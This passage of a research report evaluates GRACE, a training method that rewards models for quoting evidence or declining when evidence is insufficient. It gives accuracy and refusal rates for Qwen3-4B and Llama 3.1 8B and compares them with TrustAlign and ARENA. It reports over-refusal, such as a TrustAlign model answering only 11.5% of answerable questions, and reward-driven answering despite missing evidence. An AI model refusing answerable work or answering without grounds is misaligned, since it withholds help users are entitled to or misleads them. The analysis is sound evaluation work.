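| Correctly states that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly decides to use the evidence | 1.5 + c |

The bonus c depends on how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference versions. It gives the model a reason to quote and answer accurately, but it also tilts the decision towards answering. If q is the model's estimate of the chance that the evidence is sufficient, answering has the higher expected reward when

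q × (1 + c) > 1 − q, or equivalently q > 1 / (2 + c).

If the expected bonus is 1, for example, the model should answer whenever q is above one third. The reward therefore implies a refusal threshold, much as the cost rule does.

The next table compares two models before and after this training. "Before" is the original model with three solved examples in its prompt.

| Model and question set | Correct answers, before and after | Correct refusals, before and after |
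|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER (scientific papers) | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On QASPER, Qwen3-4B gained about 82 correct refusals and lost about 55 correct answers. This trade-off depends on how often evidence is missing, which was 17% of the time in this test. In a set of 1,000 questions where only 5% lacked evidence, the same rates would give about 16 more correct refusals and 44 fewer correct answers.

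Llama showed the opposite result on HotpotQA. Before training, it got few of the answerable questions right and declined most of the unanswerable ones. After training, it answered far more questions correctly but declined fewer than half of the unanswerable ones. The imbalance in the reward may have contributed, though it did not have this effect on QASPER.

A "refusal" here can also include an answer from memory, as long as the trained model warns that the evidence is insufficient. The test counts that warning as correct. An operator who wants to withhold such answers has to add a rule to do so.

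Other training methods produced less balanced models. Trained with TrustAlign, the same Qwen3-4B base model correctly refused 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones. Trained with ARENA, it correctly answered 90.5% of the answerable questions but refused only 38.7% of the unanswerable ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute ARENA's low refusal rate to a reward that does not cover missing evidence, so the model learns to answer regardless.

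GRACE's reward similarly does not account for false evidence. The training examples include passages with the answer removed, but none with the answer deliberately changed. Zhao and colleagues did not test misleading passages. A model that has learned to find and quote sufficient evidence could quote a planted error as readily as a true statement.
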